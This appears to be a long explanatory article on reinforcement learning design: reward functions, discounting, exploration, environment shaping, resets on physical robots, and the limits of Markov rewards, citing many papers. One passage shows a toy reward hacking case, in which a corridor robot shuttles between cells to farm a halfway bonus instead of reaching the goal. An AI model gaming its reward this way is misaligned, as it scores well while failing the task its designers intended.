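# What designers must supply to reinforcement learning agents: rewards, goals, world models and demonstrations

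## What a reinforcement learning agent is given before it starts

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward, a number it receives after each action. Supervised learning trains on examples labeled with the right answers, whereas a reinforcement learning agent receives only the rewards and must learn through practice which of its actions led to them. Engineers use the method for game-playing programs and robots. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) follows it from early problems small enough to fit in a table to the training of language models on human feedback and reasoning.

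Before a reinforcement learning agent begins its trial and error, people decide what it observes, which actions it can take, when an attempt ends and how much reward each outcome brings. They may also give it a simulator to plan with, or recordings of a person doing the task.

### The loop of observation, action and reward

The agent receives an observation, such as a camera image or a board position. Its policy, a rule that is now usually implemented as a neural network, picks an action based on that observation. The environment, which is everything the agent interacts with, changes in response and sends back a new observation and a reward. As this cycle repeats, the learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that actions that led to high reward become more likely. Many tasks are divided into episodes, such as single games or runs through a maze, and the environment resets to a starting position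 after each one.

Kaelbling, Littman and Moore's 1996 survey *Reinforcement Learning* presents this loop as a dialogue in which the agent receives reinforcements of 7 units, then −4, then 5. The agent is not told what it should have done instead.

Sutton and Barto's textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* counts a robot's motors, linkages and sensors as part of the environment, because the agent cannot change them at will. It also places the computation of reward outside the agent, even when that computation physically happens inside the machine, because the reward defines the task and the agent must not be free to rewrite it.

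### The Markov decision process, and who fills it in

Researchers write the loop down as a Markov decision process, or MDP. Devidze (2024), in *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, defines it as a tuple of six things: states, actions, a transition rule, a reward function, a discount factor and a distribution of starting states. (Some definitions leave out the starting states.)

For example, a robot stands in a corridor of five cells, numbered 0 to 4. It starts in cell 0 with a wall behind it. The goal is cell 4, four steps away, and reaching it gives a reward of 10.

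| Element | In the corridor | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| States: the situations that can arise | The five cells | The designer, in a simulator; the physical world, for a real robot |
| Actions: what the agent can do in each state | One cell forward or one back (from cell 0, only forward) | The designer, within the limits of the hardware |
| Transition rule: the probability of each next state, given the current state and action | Every move succeeds | The simulator's programmer; for a real robot, physics, and nobody need have written it down |
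| Reward function: the number for each step | 10 on entering cell 4, otherwise 0 | The designer |
| Discount factor: how much a delay shrinks a reward | 0.99 | The designer |
| Starting states | Always cell 0 | The designer, through the reset |

"Markov" means that the next state and reward can depend only on the current state and action, not on anything earlier. Sutton and Barto treat this as a requirement on how the designer describes the state. If the robot's wheels slip when its battery runs low, the state must include the battery charge as well as the cell number. Often the agent cannot see the whole state. Kevin Murphy's overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) starts from the general case, in which the environment has a hidden state and the agent receives observations derived from it. The MDP is the special case in which the observation reveals the whole state.

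### What the robot earns, and why it may never find out

The agent maximises the return, which is the sum of rewards over an episode with later rewards discounted. If R₁ is the reward after the first action, R₂ the reward after the second and γ the discount factor, then

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + γ³R₄ + …

Walking straight to the goal produces the rewards 0, 0, 0, 10, so the return is 10 × 0.99³ ≈ 9.70. The exponent is 3 because the first reward is not discounted. A robot that takes one step back along the way needs six steps and gets 10 × 0.99⁵ ≈ 9.51.

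Without the discount, both routes would return exactly 10. Sutton and Barto pose a puzzle in which a designer gives a maze robot +1 for escaping and 0 at all other times, adds up the rewards without discounting, and finds that the robot doesn't improve. The designer wanted a fast escape, but the robot probably doesn't improve because escaping after ten thousand steps scores the same as escaping after ten.

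The discount factor can change which behaviour is best. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tests agents in a corridor of 100 states, with a reward of 1 for visiting the far end and 0.001 for visiting the near end, next to where the agent starts. The small reward is meant as a trap for agents that explore too little, and at a discount factor of 0.99 it is one. But at 0.9, a reward of 1 that lies 98 steps away shrinks to about 0.00004, so it is optimal to stay at the near end and collect 0.001 for ever.

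The robot can learn to go forward through Q-learning, a standard method that keeps an estimate of the return for every pair of cell and action. After each move, the algorithm shifts the relevant estimate towards the reward just received plus 0.99 times the best estimate in the new cell. If all the estimates start at zero, they stay there until the robot first enters cell 4, because every reward before then is zero. Until that point, the robot can only guess whether to go forward or back. The first arrival raises the estimate for going forward from cell 3. Later passes raise the estimates for earlier cells, one cell at a time, until the estimates for going forward settle at 10, 9.90, 9.80 and 9.70, in that order from cell 3 back.

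Suppose the robot chooses each step by tossing a coin. *Markov Chains 2* (2020), a set of university lecture notes, gives the average time for such a walk to cover n steps as n². In the four-step corridor, the first cell forward takes 1 step and the next three take 3, 5 and 7 on average, which makes 16. A corridor of 100 steps takes 10,000. The robot can get there if it has unlimited time, but episodes are usually capped. Gymnasium's *Create a Custom Environment*, a tutorial for a software library that researchers use to build environments, caps episodes in its small grid world at 300 steps. Under that cap, the robot would reach the end of the 100-step corridor in fewer than one episode in ten million. If the robot instead steps back two times out of three, the average without a cap rises from 16 to 48 for four steps, and from 400 to about 4.2 million for twenty.

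Researchers often use a harsher corridor, where one wrong choice anywhere forfeits the reward. With two actions per step and N steps, one sequence in 2^N succeeds. *Efficient exploration with Double Uncertain Value Networks* (2017) tested epsilon-greedy on such chains. This common strategy takes the action with the highest current estimate, except for a random action some of the time (5% in this experiment). It learned nothing, even on the shortest chain. *Diverse Priors for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) allowed 5,000 episodes on a similar task. Purely random action solved a chain of length 11, epsilon-greedy reached only 8, and the paper's own method, designed for exploration, reached 17. Random action did better than epsilon-greedy because there is nothing to learn from before the first reward, and until then epsilon-greedy mostly repeats the actions it rates highest, without any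 evidence for those ratings.

A sparse reward, like the corridor's, is non-zero only at rare events such as success. A dense reward gives feedback at most steps. The Gymnasium tutorial shows both for the same grid world. The sparse version gives 1 at the target and 0 elsewhere, and the suggested improvements subtract either 0.01 per step or a tenth of the distance to the target. *Intrinsic Exploration as Multi-Objective RL* (2020) measured how much dense feedback can matter. With reward only at the goal, epsilon-greedy's search time grew exponentially with the length of the chain, while that of a method designed for exploration grew linearly. When every non-goal state gave a reward of -1, epsilon-greedy did about as well as the specialised method. This is probably because each visit lowers a state's estimated value, which leads the agent to try unvisited states with higher estimates.

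### The score people care about and the score that trains

The robot's owner still needs a way to judge how well it performs, such as the share of runs in which it reaches the goal within ten steps. This is a task metric, the measure of success the designer cares about. It can stay fixed while engineers try five different training rewards.

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox et al., 2021) formally distinguishes a performance metric from a reward function. The metric assigns a number to a whole policy, so it can rank policies, while the reward function assigns a number to a single transition from one state through an action to the next. Summing the rewards gives a score for the whole run, called the return, but ranking policies by return is not guaranteed to produce the ranking the designer had in mind.

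*A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) points out that nobody can directly measure an objective like "minimize passenger discomfort", so designers have to pick measurable proxies before they can write a reward. Some proxies are easy to find, such as trip duration in seconds for an objective about time. Where none exists, the framework recommends breaking the objective into more concrete parts. Designers can therefore make mistakes both in choosing what to measure and in turning the measurement into rewards.

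Designers can define success separately from the reward. In *Training RL Agents for Multi-Objective Network Defense Tasks* (2025), agents learn to defend computer networks. Each task has a yes-or-no goal and a numerical metric, and the software computes the reward from both. It can evaluate the metric only at the end of the episode, for a sparse reward, or at every step, for a dense one. The designer can therefore change how often the agent gets feedback without redefining success.

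### Agents that plan and agents that do not

Every MDP has a transition rule, but the agent may have no access to it. A model-free agent learns only from the steps it takes, like the Q-learning robot above. A model-based agent has a world model, meaning anything that predicts what follows from an action, and can use it to test actions without taking them. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) lists the policy, the environment, the reward, the estimates of long-run value and the model as elements of a reinforcement learning system, and treats only the model as optional.

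In the corridor, a correct model and the reward function together remove the exploration problem. The robot can calculate values backwards from the goal (10, 9.90, 9.80, 9.70), then walk straight there on its first attempt. A simulator gives this advantage only if the agent may query it for planning. Many model-free agents train in simulators but experience them one step at a time, as they would the physical world.

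Knowing the rules does not always help this much. Sutton and Barto note that a person can know exactly how a Rubik's cube works and still be unable to solve it. An agent that uses a model must also either get it from a designer or learn it from data. Kaelbling, Littman and Moore note that classical planning methods need someone to define the transitions in advance. Ding (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes agents that learn a world model, with benefits that depend on the model's accuracy and speed.

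### What designers hand over

Designers supply five kinds of input, though few agents get all five. Each spares the agent some discovery.

- The interface is the set of observations and actions. A robot that receives its cell number does not have to learn to recognise its position from camera pixels.
- The goal is the outcome that counts as success. The Gymnasium grid world includes the target's coordinates in each observation, so the agent need not search the grid to learn where the target is.
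- The reward function turns the goal into numbers. If it charges for distance from the target, the agent need not reach the target once before finding out which direction is better.
- A world model saves the agent from having to make a move to learn where it leads.
- Demonstrations, recorded examples of someone or something performing the task, save it from having to stumble on its first success.

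Some of this information defines the task, and some only makes the task learnable. A practical test is whether changing the information changes the best possible behaviour. If the corridor's reward moves from cell 4 to cell 2, the robot should do something else, so the location of the reward defines the task. Without a world model or a recording of a successful run, the best route stays the same, but the robot takes longer to find it. Devidze marks this distinction with separate symbols for the original reward, which specifies the task, and a designed reward, which a teacher substitutes to speed up learning. In Devidze's experiments, the agents train on the designed reward, but the original one measures their performance.

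The same kind of input can either help an agent learn a task or define the task itself. When a reward function already specifies the task, demonstrations only help the agent learn it. In behaviour cloning, which trains a policy to repeat recorded actions, the demonstrations are the only specification of the task. The interface can also play either role. Removing the "back" action would make the corridor trivial to learn without changing the best route. But an agent in the grid world that observes only its distance from the target cannot distinguish positions at the same distance, so the best behaviour may be out of its reach.

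Rewards cause the most trouble here, because the designer uses the same number to define the task and to help the agent learn it. Suppose the designer adds 1 point each time the robot enters cell 2, as encouragement at the halfway mark. Walking straight to the goal now returns about 10.7, but shuttling between cells 1 and 2 forever returns about 49.7, so a competent learner will shuttle. The intended hint has changed the task and made reward hacking possible, where an agent scores highly but fails at what the designer intended. The best-known way to add intermediate rewards safely is potential-based shaping. Sutton and Barto prefer to put such advice in the agent's initial policy or initial estimates instead of the reward. In the corridor, the designer could start every estimate for "forward" at 1 instead of 0. This gives the robot the hint without changing the return, and experience can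 correct the hint if it is wrong.

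## Observations, actions, resets and stopping rules

The corridor robot's observations, actions and starting state were easy to choose because there were few options. For a legged robot in a physics simulator, engineers can choose from hundreds of quantities to observe and several ways to command each motor, and it isn't obvious when an attempt has failed. Engineers make these choices before they tune any reward, and a poor choice can prevent the agent from learning anything.

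### What the agent observes and what its outputs do

Engineers rarely pass the agent everything in the simulator's memory, though that would take the least thought. Park, Margolis and Agrawal (2024), in *Position*, give the example of Anymal, a four-legged robot in IsaacGymEnvs, a widely used collection of simulated robot tasks. Its designers compute the body's velocity relative to the robot's heading, so trotting north and trotting east produce the same numbers. They add the direction of gravity in the robot's own frame, the commanded speed, the joint angles and speeds, and the previous actions. They rescale several of these and leave out the rest of the simulator's state.

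Redundant information can still be worth including. The positions of a robot's joints in space can be computed from its joint angles, but Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020), in *Learning to Locomote*, found that a simulated humanoid learned faster when given the positions as well, though its final performance was the same. They also found that removing the signals that report which parts of the body touch the ground worsened results for a simulated ant with six contact points but made no difference to three simpler bodies.

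Whether a task is learnable sometimes depends on what the agent observes. Jaswal, Baghel and Chopra (2026), in *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Interfaces with Large Language Models*, used a grid world where the agent must place one object next to another and by default observes only the 7 × 7 patch of cells around it. A search for better rewards reached 19% success with that observation, while a search for better observations, with the reward unchanged, reached 99%. Designers of language-model agents must also choose what the agent observes. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that plain text, such as terminal output, works with any model but loses the visual layout that a screenshot keeps.

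On the action side, the least processed choice is for the policy to output motor torques directly. Usually a hand-built controller sits in between. For the Allegro hand, a robot hand that turns an object to a target orientation, the policy outputs a target angle for each joint. The code averages it with the previous target to smooth the motion and then computes

torque = 3 × (target angle − current angle) − 0.1 × joint speed

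If a joint is 0.5 radians short of its target and moving towards it at 1 radian per second, the controller applies a torque of 1.4. If the joint is still moving at that speed when it reaches the target, the torque becomes −0.1 and brakes it. An agent that outputs raw torques has to learn to brake by trial and error. But the controller also restricts which torques the policy can produce.

### Where episodes begin, when they stop and what comes first

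The designer chooses how much the starting state varies between resets. Reda and colleagues measured the effect of this choice on simulated walking robots, whose joints by default start within 0.1 radians of a fixed pose. A two-legged walker trained and tested this way scored 2,459, but the same policy scored about 10 when its joints could start anywhere in their full range. Training on the full range raised the score on that wider test to 585, so variety made the policy more robust but the learning problem much harder. The wider range made little difference for a simulated cheetah, and they suggest that bodies that are stable on the ground soon settle into similar states wherever they start.

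Varied starting states can be hard to produce. If a program randomly shifts the dishes in a simulated dishwasher, most of them end up overlapping. Park and colleagues report that engineers instead drop objects from a height in random order, or let a robot walk from flat ground onto rough terrain, so that the physics engine produces a valid arrangement.

Early termination ends an episode once the attempt looks lost. In IsaacGymEnvs, an episode ends for Anymal when anything but a foot touches the ground, for the humanoid when its torso drops below a set height, and for the hand when the object falls. This keeps the walking robots from spending most of their practice lying on the floor. But a stopping rule also interacts with the reward. If the agent loses a point at every step and falling ends the episode, an agent that cannot yet reach the goal gets the highest total reward by falling at once.

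Time limits can also distort the agent's estimates of future reward. Suppose the limit interrupts the corridor robot in cell 3, one step from the goal. If Q-learning treats the interruption as a true ending, it counts no future reward and lowers its estimate for a good move. The remedy, which Reda and colleagues discuss as the "infinite bootstrap" trick, is to keep counting the estimated future reward when an episode stops only because of the time limit.

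Designers can also order the practice from easy to hard, which is called a curriculum. An engineer training a four-legged robot to run may command low speeds at first and raise them gradually. Language models now write some curricula. *Weights or Skills?* (2026), a survey of robot learning, describes Eurekaverse, in which a language model proposes progressively harder obstacle courses and the resulting parkour skills transfer to a real robot. In *From Trainee to Trainer* (2026), the model being trained designs its own curriculum. After each round, it reviews its results on a path-planning puzzle and sets the next round's map sizes, share of holes and share of puzzles that require waiting.

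### Environment shaping as a two-level search

Park and colleagues call all of this work environment shaping, extending the older term "reward shaping" to every part of the environment that people adjust to make learning easier. They distinguish three environments. For a robot that unloads dishwashers, an engineer first models a handful of loaded dishwashers. The engineer uses some as the reference environment, which guides the design, and holds back others as the test environment, used only to score the finished policy. The engineer then changes the reference environment's observations, actions, rewards, starting states and stopping rules to produce the shaped environment, the only one the agent trains in.

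If f is the set of changes, J the score and π the policy, the problem is to

choose f to maximise J(π\*; test environment), where π\* is the policy that maximises J(π; f(reference environment)).

The learning algorithm handles the inner level, the search for π\*. A person usually handles the outer level by watching the trained policy, guessing what went wrong, revising f and training again. Scoring the policy in the test environment protects against hints that change the task. The corridor robot that shuttles back and forth for its halfway bonus would earn a high return in the shaped environment and nothing in the test environment, so the engineer would discard the bonus. Each revision requires a full training run.

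### What happens when one choice is removed

Park and colleagues measured how much these choices matter in three IsaacGymEnvs tasks. They undid one hand-made choice at a time, retrained the policy and scored it in the fully unshaped environment. Scores are comparable only within a column, and Anymal's are negative, so closer to zero is better.

| Training environment | Allegro hand | Humanoid | Anymal |
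|---|---|---|---|
| All choices kept | 38,777 | 7,554 | −45 |
| Sparse reward | 0 | 5,237 | −2,789 |
| Unshaped actions | 21,530 | 67 | −2,499 |
| Unshaped observations | 2,114 | 0 | −2,656 |
| No early termination | 0 | 705 | −43 |
| Single starting state | 0 | 5,735 | −17 |
| Single goal | 141,155 | not reported | −2,516 |

Using raw observations ruined performance on all three tasks. The other choices varied in importance. Without early termination, the hand learned nothing and the humanoid lost nine tenths of its score, but Anymal did slightly better. Park and colleagues nevertheless write that early termination significantly helped all three.

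The humanoid's result collapsed from 7,554 to 67, even though its shaped actions were only torques multiplied by a scale factor. Removing that multiplication was enough to stop the robot learning, which shows how fragile training is. It also means that "shaping" here includes some very small amounts of engineering.

Training the hand on a single goal more than tripled its score, probably because the unshaped test also uses one fixed goal and practice on many goals trained a skill the test did not measure. If so, varied goals would still make sense for training a useful hand, even though they lower the score on this test. This explanation does not fit Anymal, whose score fell sharply with a single goal. The table gives one number per setting and no spread across training runs, so small differences such as −45 against −43 mean little.

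### Is this the main bottleneck?

Park and colleagues conclude that shaping limits the use of reinforcement learning in robotics more than the learning algorithm does, and that benchmarks hide the problem because someone has already shaped them. Their table supports the point about benchmarks well. A new algorithm's score on the humanoid task measures how it performs after other people have chosen the observations, the action scale and the stopping rule, and the same algorithm might score near zero on a new robot. Park and colleagues therefore propose benchmarks that start from unshaped environments.

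The comparison with algorithms is less well supported. Every row of the table changes the environment while keeping the algorithm fixed, so the experiment cannot show which matters more. The other evidence is that IsaacGymEnvs gets good results from plain networks and default algorithm settings, which suggests where engineers put their effort but does not measure it.

A later paper, *HARBOR* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026), supplies part of the missing comparison. It describes a system of language-model agents that sets up and tunes robot training. In one experiment, the agents tuned three standard algorithms on 12 existing tasks, using at most twice the default training time, and matched or beat the default settings on 11 of them. One algorithm had failed with its original settings at two tasks in which a pair of robot hands opens or closes a door, but it learned both after tuning. So the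 algorithm's settings can also determine whether a task is learnable. However, the tuning included rescaling observations and rewards, which Park and colleagues would count as shaping if it appeared in the environment's code. The line between environment and algorithm therefore depends partly on where the rescaling is coded.

Yin, Westenbroek and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* that exploration is the bottleneck, because extra computing power is wasted when the agent keeps revisiting the same few situations. Their method, OmniReset, generates four kinds of starting state, with the gripper away from the object, touching it, holding it in the air, or in contact with it close to the goal. Agents first learned to succeed from the states near the goal and then from further back, so a curriculum emerged without anyone writing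 one. The same reward function and algorithm settings served every task, including inserting a peg and screwing in a table leg. On the harder versions, OmniReset clearly beat three methods that each had 100 demonstrations.

This result confirms that the environment matters, since resets are part of environment shaping, but a single method replaced most of the task-by-task engineering. The method needed many simulations running in parallel. With fewer, agents made progress when they started near the goal but struggled with the whole task. The user still names the object to move, supplies the goal positions and marks out the workspace. The method also relies on a program that can find workable grasps, and Yin and colleagues expect these to be harder to find for two-armed robots and many-fingered hands.

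Shaping is therefore a major bottleneck, and researchers had neglected it, but nobody has shown that it outweighs the algorithm in general.

### Automating the choices

Park and colleagues tried to automate the design of Anymal's other settings with Eureka, a method in which a language model writes reward code and improves it over several rounds. On a scale where the human design scored 0.973, Eureka scored 0.967 for observations alone and 0.982 for actions alone. The score fell to 0.196 when it designed rewards and observations together, and GPT-4 produced no working code for rewards, observations and actions together.

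Improving the parts one at a time does not reliably avoid this problem. Park and colleagues simulated an engineer who works this way, with the human design available at every step. In all three tasks, the search could get stuck at a combination that no single change improved, and escaping required changing two to four parts at once.

By 2026, searching for observations and rewards together could work. LIMEN, a system from Jaswal and colleagues, has a language model write code for both, trains an agent on each candidate and feeds the results back for 30 rounds. A search costs about $3 to $11 in model fees and takes between one and seven hours of GPU time. The best designs reached 99%, 99% and 85% success on three grid tasks, and 45% and 48% on two robot tasks. Searching over rewards alone did better on one of the robot tasks, at 70%, but failed on the two harder grid tasks. The joint search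 was unreliable on the hardest grid task, where only two of five repeated searches found a good design and the other three stayed below 10%. People still supplied the simulator, the actions, the starting states and the measure of success.

In *A General Approach of Automated Environment Design*, Wolgast (2025) tunes the environment like any other group of settings, without a language model. For five problems in running a power grid, the method searches over 15 design variables, including which redundant grid measurements the agent observes and how much of its training data is realistic rather than random. The resulting designs consistently beat a manual one. Wolgast warns that such a search can fit the environment to the one algorithm used during tuning.

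More ambitious systems write the whole environment from a description in ordinary language, but an environment can run without being learnable. In *LLMs as MDP Designers*, Je-Gal, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked several systems to build five robot tasks, ten times each. For the humanoid, the coding agent Claude Code produced an environment that ran in nine of ten attempts, but none trained a policy that met the success criteria. Typical faults among the systems tested were rewards that conflicted with the stopping rule and minor reward terms large enough to outweigh the main one. The team's own system, ARPG, sets the objective, variables and constraints, in that order, before the states, actions and rewards, with checks along the way. It succeeded in four of ten attempts on the humanoid and nine of ten on a reaching task. When it wrote these parts in parallel instead, the reaching environments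 still ran but no policy succeeded.

Li and colleagues' system goes further, testing each piece before it builds the next. For example, it sends random actions to a new controller and checks that the arm moves in the commanded direction. Its policies succeeded in 88.5% to 100% of attempts on four tasks in the simulator where it did best, and in five to nine of ten trials on real robots. Users provided the objects in the scene, the success measures and a description of the desired behaviour. Li and colleagues warn that on unfamiliar tasks the system may need many repairs or fail outright.

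### Resets on physical robots

A simulator resets by overwriting numbers in memory, but with a physical robot, someone has to pick up the dropped object and put it back. The coin-tossing robot needs ten million or more episodes in the capped 100-step corridor. At ten seconds per reset, a person would spend over three years on resets. *Practice Is Not Free* (2026) counts the robot time, wear and human attention that each physical attempt involves.

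One remedy is for the robot to do its own resets. *Find Something You Can't Do* (2026) describes systems that learn a second policy for returning to the start, and others that choose tasks so that one ends where another begins. *Practice Is Not Free* reports that researchers used tasks that reset one another to train a robot hand for over 60 hours without human resets.

In *CRONOS* (2026), a benchmark for robots that train with few resets, robots learned less efficiently when the scene was reset less often. Returning only the arm to its usual position, which doesn't require a person, recovered some of the loss. This raised one model's success rate by 25 percentage points when the scene was reset every 320 steps, and by 10 points when it was reset every 2,560. The model had been pre-trained on data in which the arm usually started from similar positions, and it performed worse when practice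 left the arm elsewhere.

Coding agents can also write the reset routine. In Xiao, Xie and colleagues' *ENPIRE* (2026), agents write safety limits that end an episode when the robot crosses them, a program that judges success from cameras and other sensors, and a routine that restores the scene for each task. The routine often returns the robot to the start of the hardest part, such as the moment before a pin enters its hole, so that it practises that part most. People provide a few minutes of recorded successes and failures and review the results, and then the robots practise unattended. Eight robots working in parallel learned pin insertion this way in about 40 minutes, while one robot took more than an hour and a half.

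A robot that needs fewer manual resets does not always need less human preparation. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) points out that it may still depend on a specially arranged workspace, a backup controller or an expert's corrections, and recommends that evaluations record these alongside the number of resets.

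## Ways of stating a goal and what a numerical reward can express

The robots described so far learned from reward functions, and most of reinforcement learning assumes that a designer can turn any goal into one. Richard Sutton, co-author of the field's standard textbook, stated this assumption as the reward hypothesis, which holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single number that the agent receives. A designer who cannot find a reward for some task should keep looking if the hypothesis is true, but may need to supply a different kind of input if it is false. Choosing good numbers in practice is a separate difficulty.

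### Five conditions on a goal

In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) start from preferences instead of numbers. Because chance affects what happens, they treat a goal as a ranking of lotteries over histories, which are sequences of observations and actions. One lottery might give a 70% chance of one history and a 30% chance of another. They prove that a reward function can reproduce the ranking if and only if the ranking meets five conditions. The first four come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice, and the fifth is new.

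- Completeness means that the ranking covers every pair of options, though it may declare a tie. Someone who is equally happy with an apple or a banana meets this condition. Someone who cannot rank justice against mercy, and does not consider them equal either, breaks it.
- Transitivity rules out cycles. A traveller who prefers the train to the bus and the bus to the car must prefer the train to the car. The rule "take the flat that wins on at least two of rent, size and commute" breaks this condition, because flat A can beat B, B can beat C, and C can beat A.
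- Independence means that mixing the same third option into both sides cannot reverse a preference. If you prefer an apple to a banana, you also prefer a coin toss between an apple and chocolate to a coin toss between a banana and chocolate. Limits on averages break this condition. Suppose a courier firm wants to earn as much as possible with at most one breakage a day on average. The motorbike earns 100 and breaks two parcels, while the bicycle earns 40 and breaks none, so the firm picks the bicycle. Now let a coin toss decide whether the courier works at all. The motorbike averages one breakage, which is within the limit, and earns 50 against the bicycle's 20, so the firm switches.
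- Continuity means that if one option is better than a second and the second is better than a third, some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one. People who cross a road to buy coffee accept a tiny chance of an accident for a small benefit. A goal that puts safety strictly first, so that no saving of time justifies any added risk, has no such break-even point.
- Temporal γ-indifference concerns what happens first. If the same first step precedes two possible futures, it may shrink the strength of the preference between them by a factor γ between 0 and 1, but it cannot reverse the preference. A long queue before dinner may make the choice between soup and pasta matter less, but soup stays better if it was better before. A wish for variety breaks this condition, because pasta is the better dinner after soup for lunch, and soup is better after pasta.

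Formally, the fifth condition requires two lotteries over the first step t and the two futures A and B to be equally good. One lottery gives "t, then A" with probability 1/(1+γ) and B otherwise. The other gives "t, then B" with probability 1/(1+γ) and A otherwise.

The reward follows in a few lines. The first four conditions guarantee a utility u, a number for each history whose average ranks the lotteries correctly. Set the utility of an empty history to 0 and let B be that empty history. Equating the two lotteries and multiplying by 1+γ gives

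u(t, then A) = u(t) + γ(t) × u(A)

If u(t) is the reward for step t, this is the return from the corridor example, except that the discount may vary from step to step. A constant discount of 1 gives a plain total, and a discount of 0 excludes all later rewards, as the end of an episode does. Bowling and colleagues also prove the converse, that every such reward meets all five conditions, and provide a version of the theorem for the proof checker Lean.

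The first four conditions are enough to define a reward. At each step, the designer can reward the agent by the amount that step adds to the utility of the history so far. But computing this reward may require remembering the whole history. Adding the fifth condition allows a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest step.

### A task that no Markov reward expresses

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, imagine a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind and can communicate it to a learner, Bob, only through rewards. They consider three things that Alice might mean by a task:

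- a set of acceptable policies, all of them better than every other policy;
- an ordering of policies, which can also record that walking into a fire is worse than standing still, though neither reaches the goal;
- an ordering of trajectories of a fixed length, such as "reach the goal safely within thirty steps, or at least get to the halfway point within twenty".

For each of these, Abel and colleagues prove that some tasks cannot be expressed by any Markov reward. One example is an agent on a grid that observes only its position and must always move in the same direction, whichever it is.

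A smaller example shows why. A cleaning robot alternates between two rooms regardless of its actions, and sweeps each room either clockwise or anticlockwise. Its owner wants it to sweep both rooms in the same direction but does not mind which. Two of the four possible policies are acceptable.

Since the robot's choices do not affect which room comes next, its return is a contribution from room 1 plus a contribution from room 2. The two acceptable policies together use each direction once in each room, and so do the two unacceptable ones. Therefore, whatever the rewards,

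return(both clockwise) + return(both anticlockwise) = return(clockwise, anticlockwise) + return(anticlockwise, clockwise)

If both acceptable policies scored higher than both unacceptable ones, the left side would be larger than the right. So no Markov reward expresses the task. Rewarding clockwise sweeping makes one acceptable policy the best of the four but the other the worst.

The designer can fix this by adding the direction of the robot's previous sweep to the state and giving a reward of 1 whenever the robot repeats it. With a discount factor of 0.99, sweeping in one direction forever has a return of 99, whether clockwise or anticlockwise, and the robot loses a reward each time it changes direction. The robot also needs to observe the remembered direction. Otherwise, it would sometimes get 1 and sometimes 0 for the same action in the same room, for no reason it could detect.

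Bowling and colleagues trace failures of this type to temporal γ-indifference. The better direction in room 2 depends on what the robot did in room 1, just as the better dinner depended on lunch. Abel and colleagues give another, less troubling counterexample, in which Alice cares how two policies differ in a state that Bob never reaches. Bowling and colleagues object that the two policies produce identical histories, so a goal about outcomes cannot favour either.

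Abel and colleagues also provide an algorithm that takes an environment and a task and either returns a suitable reward function or reports that none exists. They ran it on randomly chosen sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no Markov reward. Such tasks are therefore not isolated exceptions, but because people do not choose tasks at random, the result is weak evidence of how often a designer will meet one. The algorithm also requires the full transition rule and a list of the acceptable policies, which designers who turn to reinforcement learning usually lack.

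How serious the limitation is depends on what counts as expressing a task. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, point out that a Markov reward can make any single deterministic policy optimal by giving a reward of 1 for the action that policy would take and 0 for every other action. They prefer a stricter test, in which the reward must rank all policies correctly, because training in a complex environment rarely finds the best policy and the reward must therefore distinguish better imperfect policies from worse ones. The stricter test seems right for robots, since few trained robots behave optimally.

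### Incomparable values, risk and several objectives

Adding memory does not help with a goal that breaks one of the first four conditions. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) question the completeness condition. Drawing on the philosopher Ruth Chang, they argue that happiness and justice, or a walk on the beach and a breakfast, may have no common measure. A reward function that covers both items in such a pair still puts them on a single numerical scale.

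One reply is that an agent has to act, so something must settle the choice. A robot taxi that can save either time or energy, for example, will end up saving one of them. This reply explains why the agent needs a way to choose, but it concedes that the reward then contains a judgement the designer never made. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan want designers to know what the five conditions exclude and to stay open to other ways of describing goals, though they do not propose giving up rewards.

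Adding memory to the state is enough to express one common form of risk aversion. Skalse and Abate give the example of preferring a certain return of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, which averages 5.5. Economists model this preference with a utility that rises more and more slowly as the return grows, such as its square root. On that scale the certain return is worth about 2.24 and the gamble about 1.66. Skalse and Abate prove that, when the discount factor is at least 0.5, no Markov reward can reproduce such a utility over all possible trajectories. The reason is that whether a gamble is worth taking depends on how much the agent has already collected. If the state includes that running total, however, the designer can set the reward at each step to the increase in the total's square root. Without discounting, these rewards add up to the square root of the final total.

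Remembering past rewards does not resolve the Allais paradox. Many people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble that offers an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of them also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. The second pair of options is the first with an 89% chance of $1 million removed from each, so this pattern of preferences violates independence. Bowling and colleagues reply to such evidence that people's behavior is distinct from their goals, but that will not convince someone who stands by both choices after seeing the conflict.

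A single numerical reward can represent several objectives, but only if the goal combines them in certain ways. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) notes that a fixed formula can merge many drives into one number, and that if the drives' weights vary with the context, the state can include the context. Skalse and Abate prove that a Markov reward can reproduce a combination of objectives only if the combination is a weighted sum. Apart from degenerate cases, this excludes maximising whichever objective is doing worst, ranking one objective strictly above another, and maximising one while keeping another above a limit.

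Bowling and colleagues reply that goals of this kind violate at least one of the conditions of rationality. This reply is less conclusive than it seems, because the courier firm with a cap on breakages is not obviously confused. It could replace the cap with a price per broken parcel, but its goal would then be slightly different.

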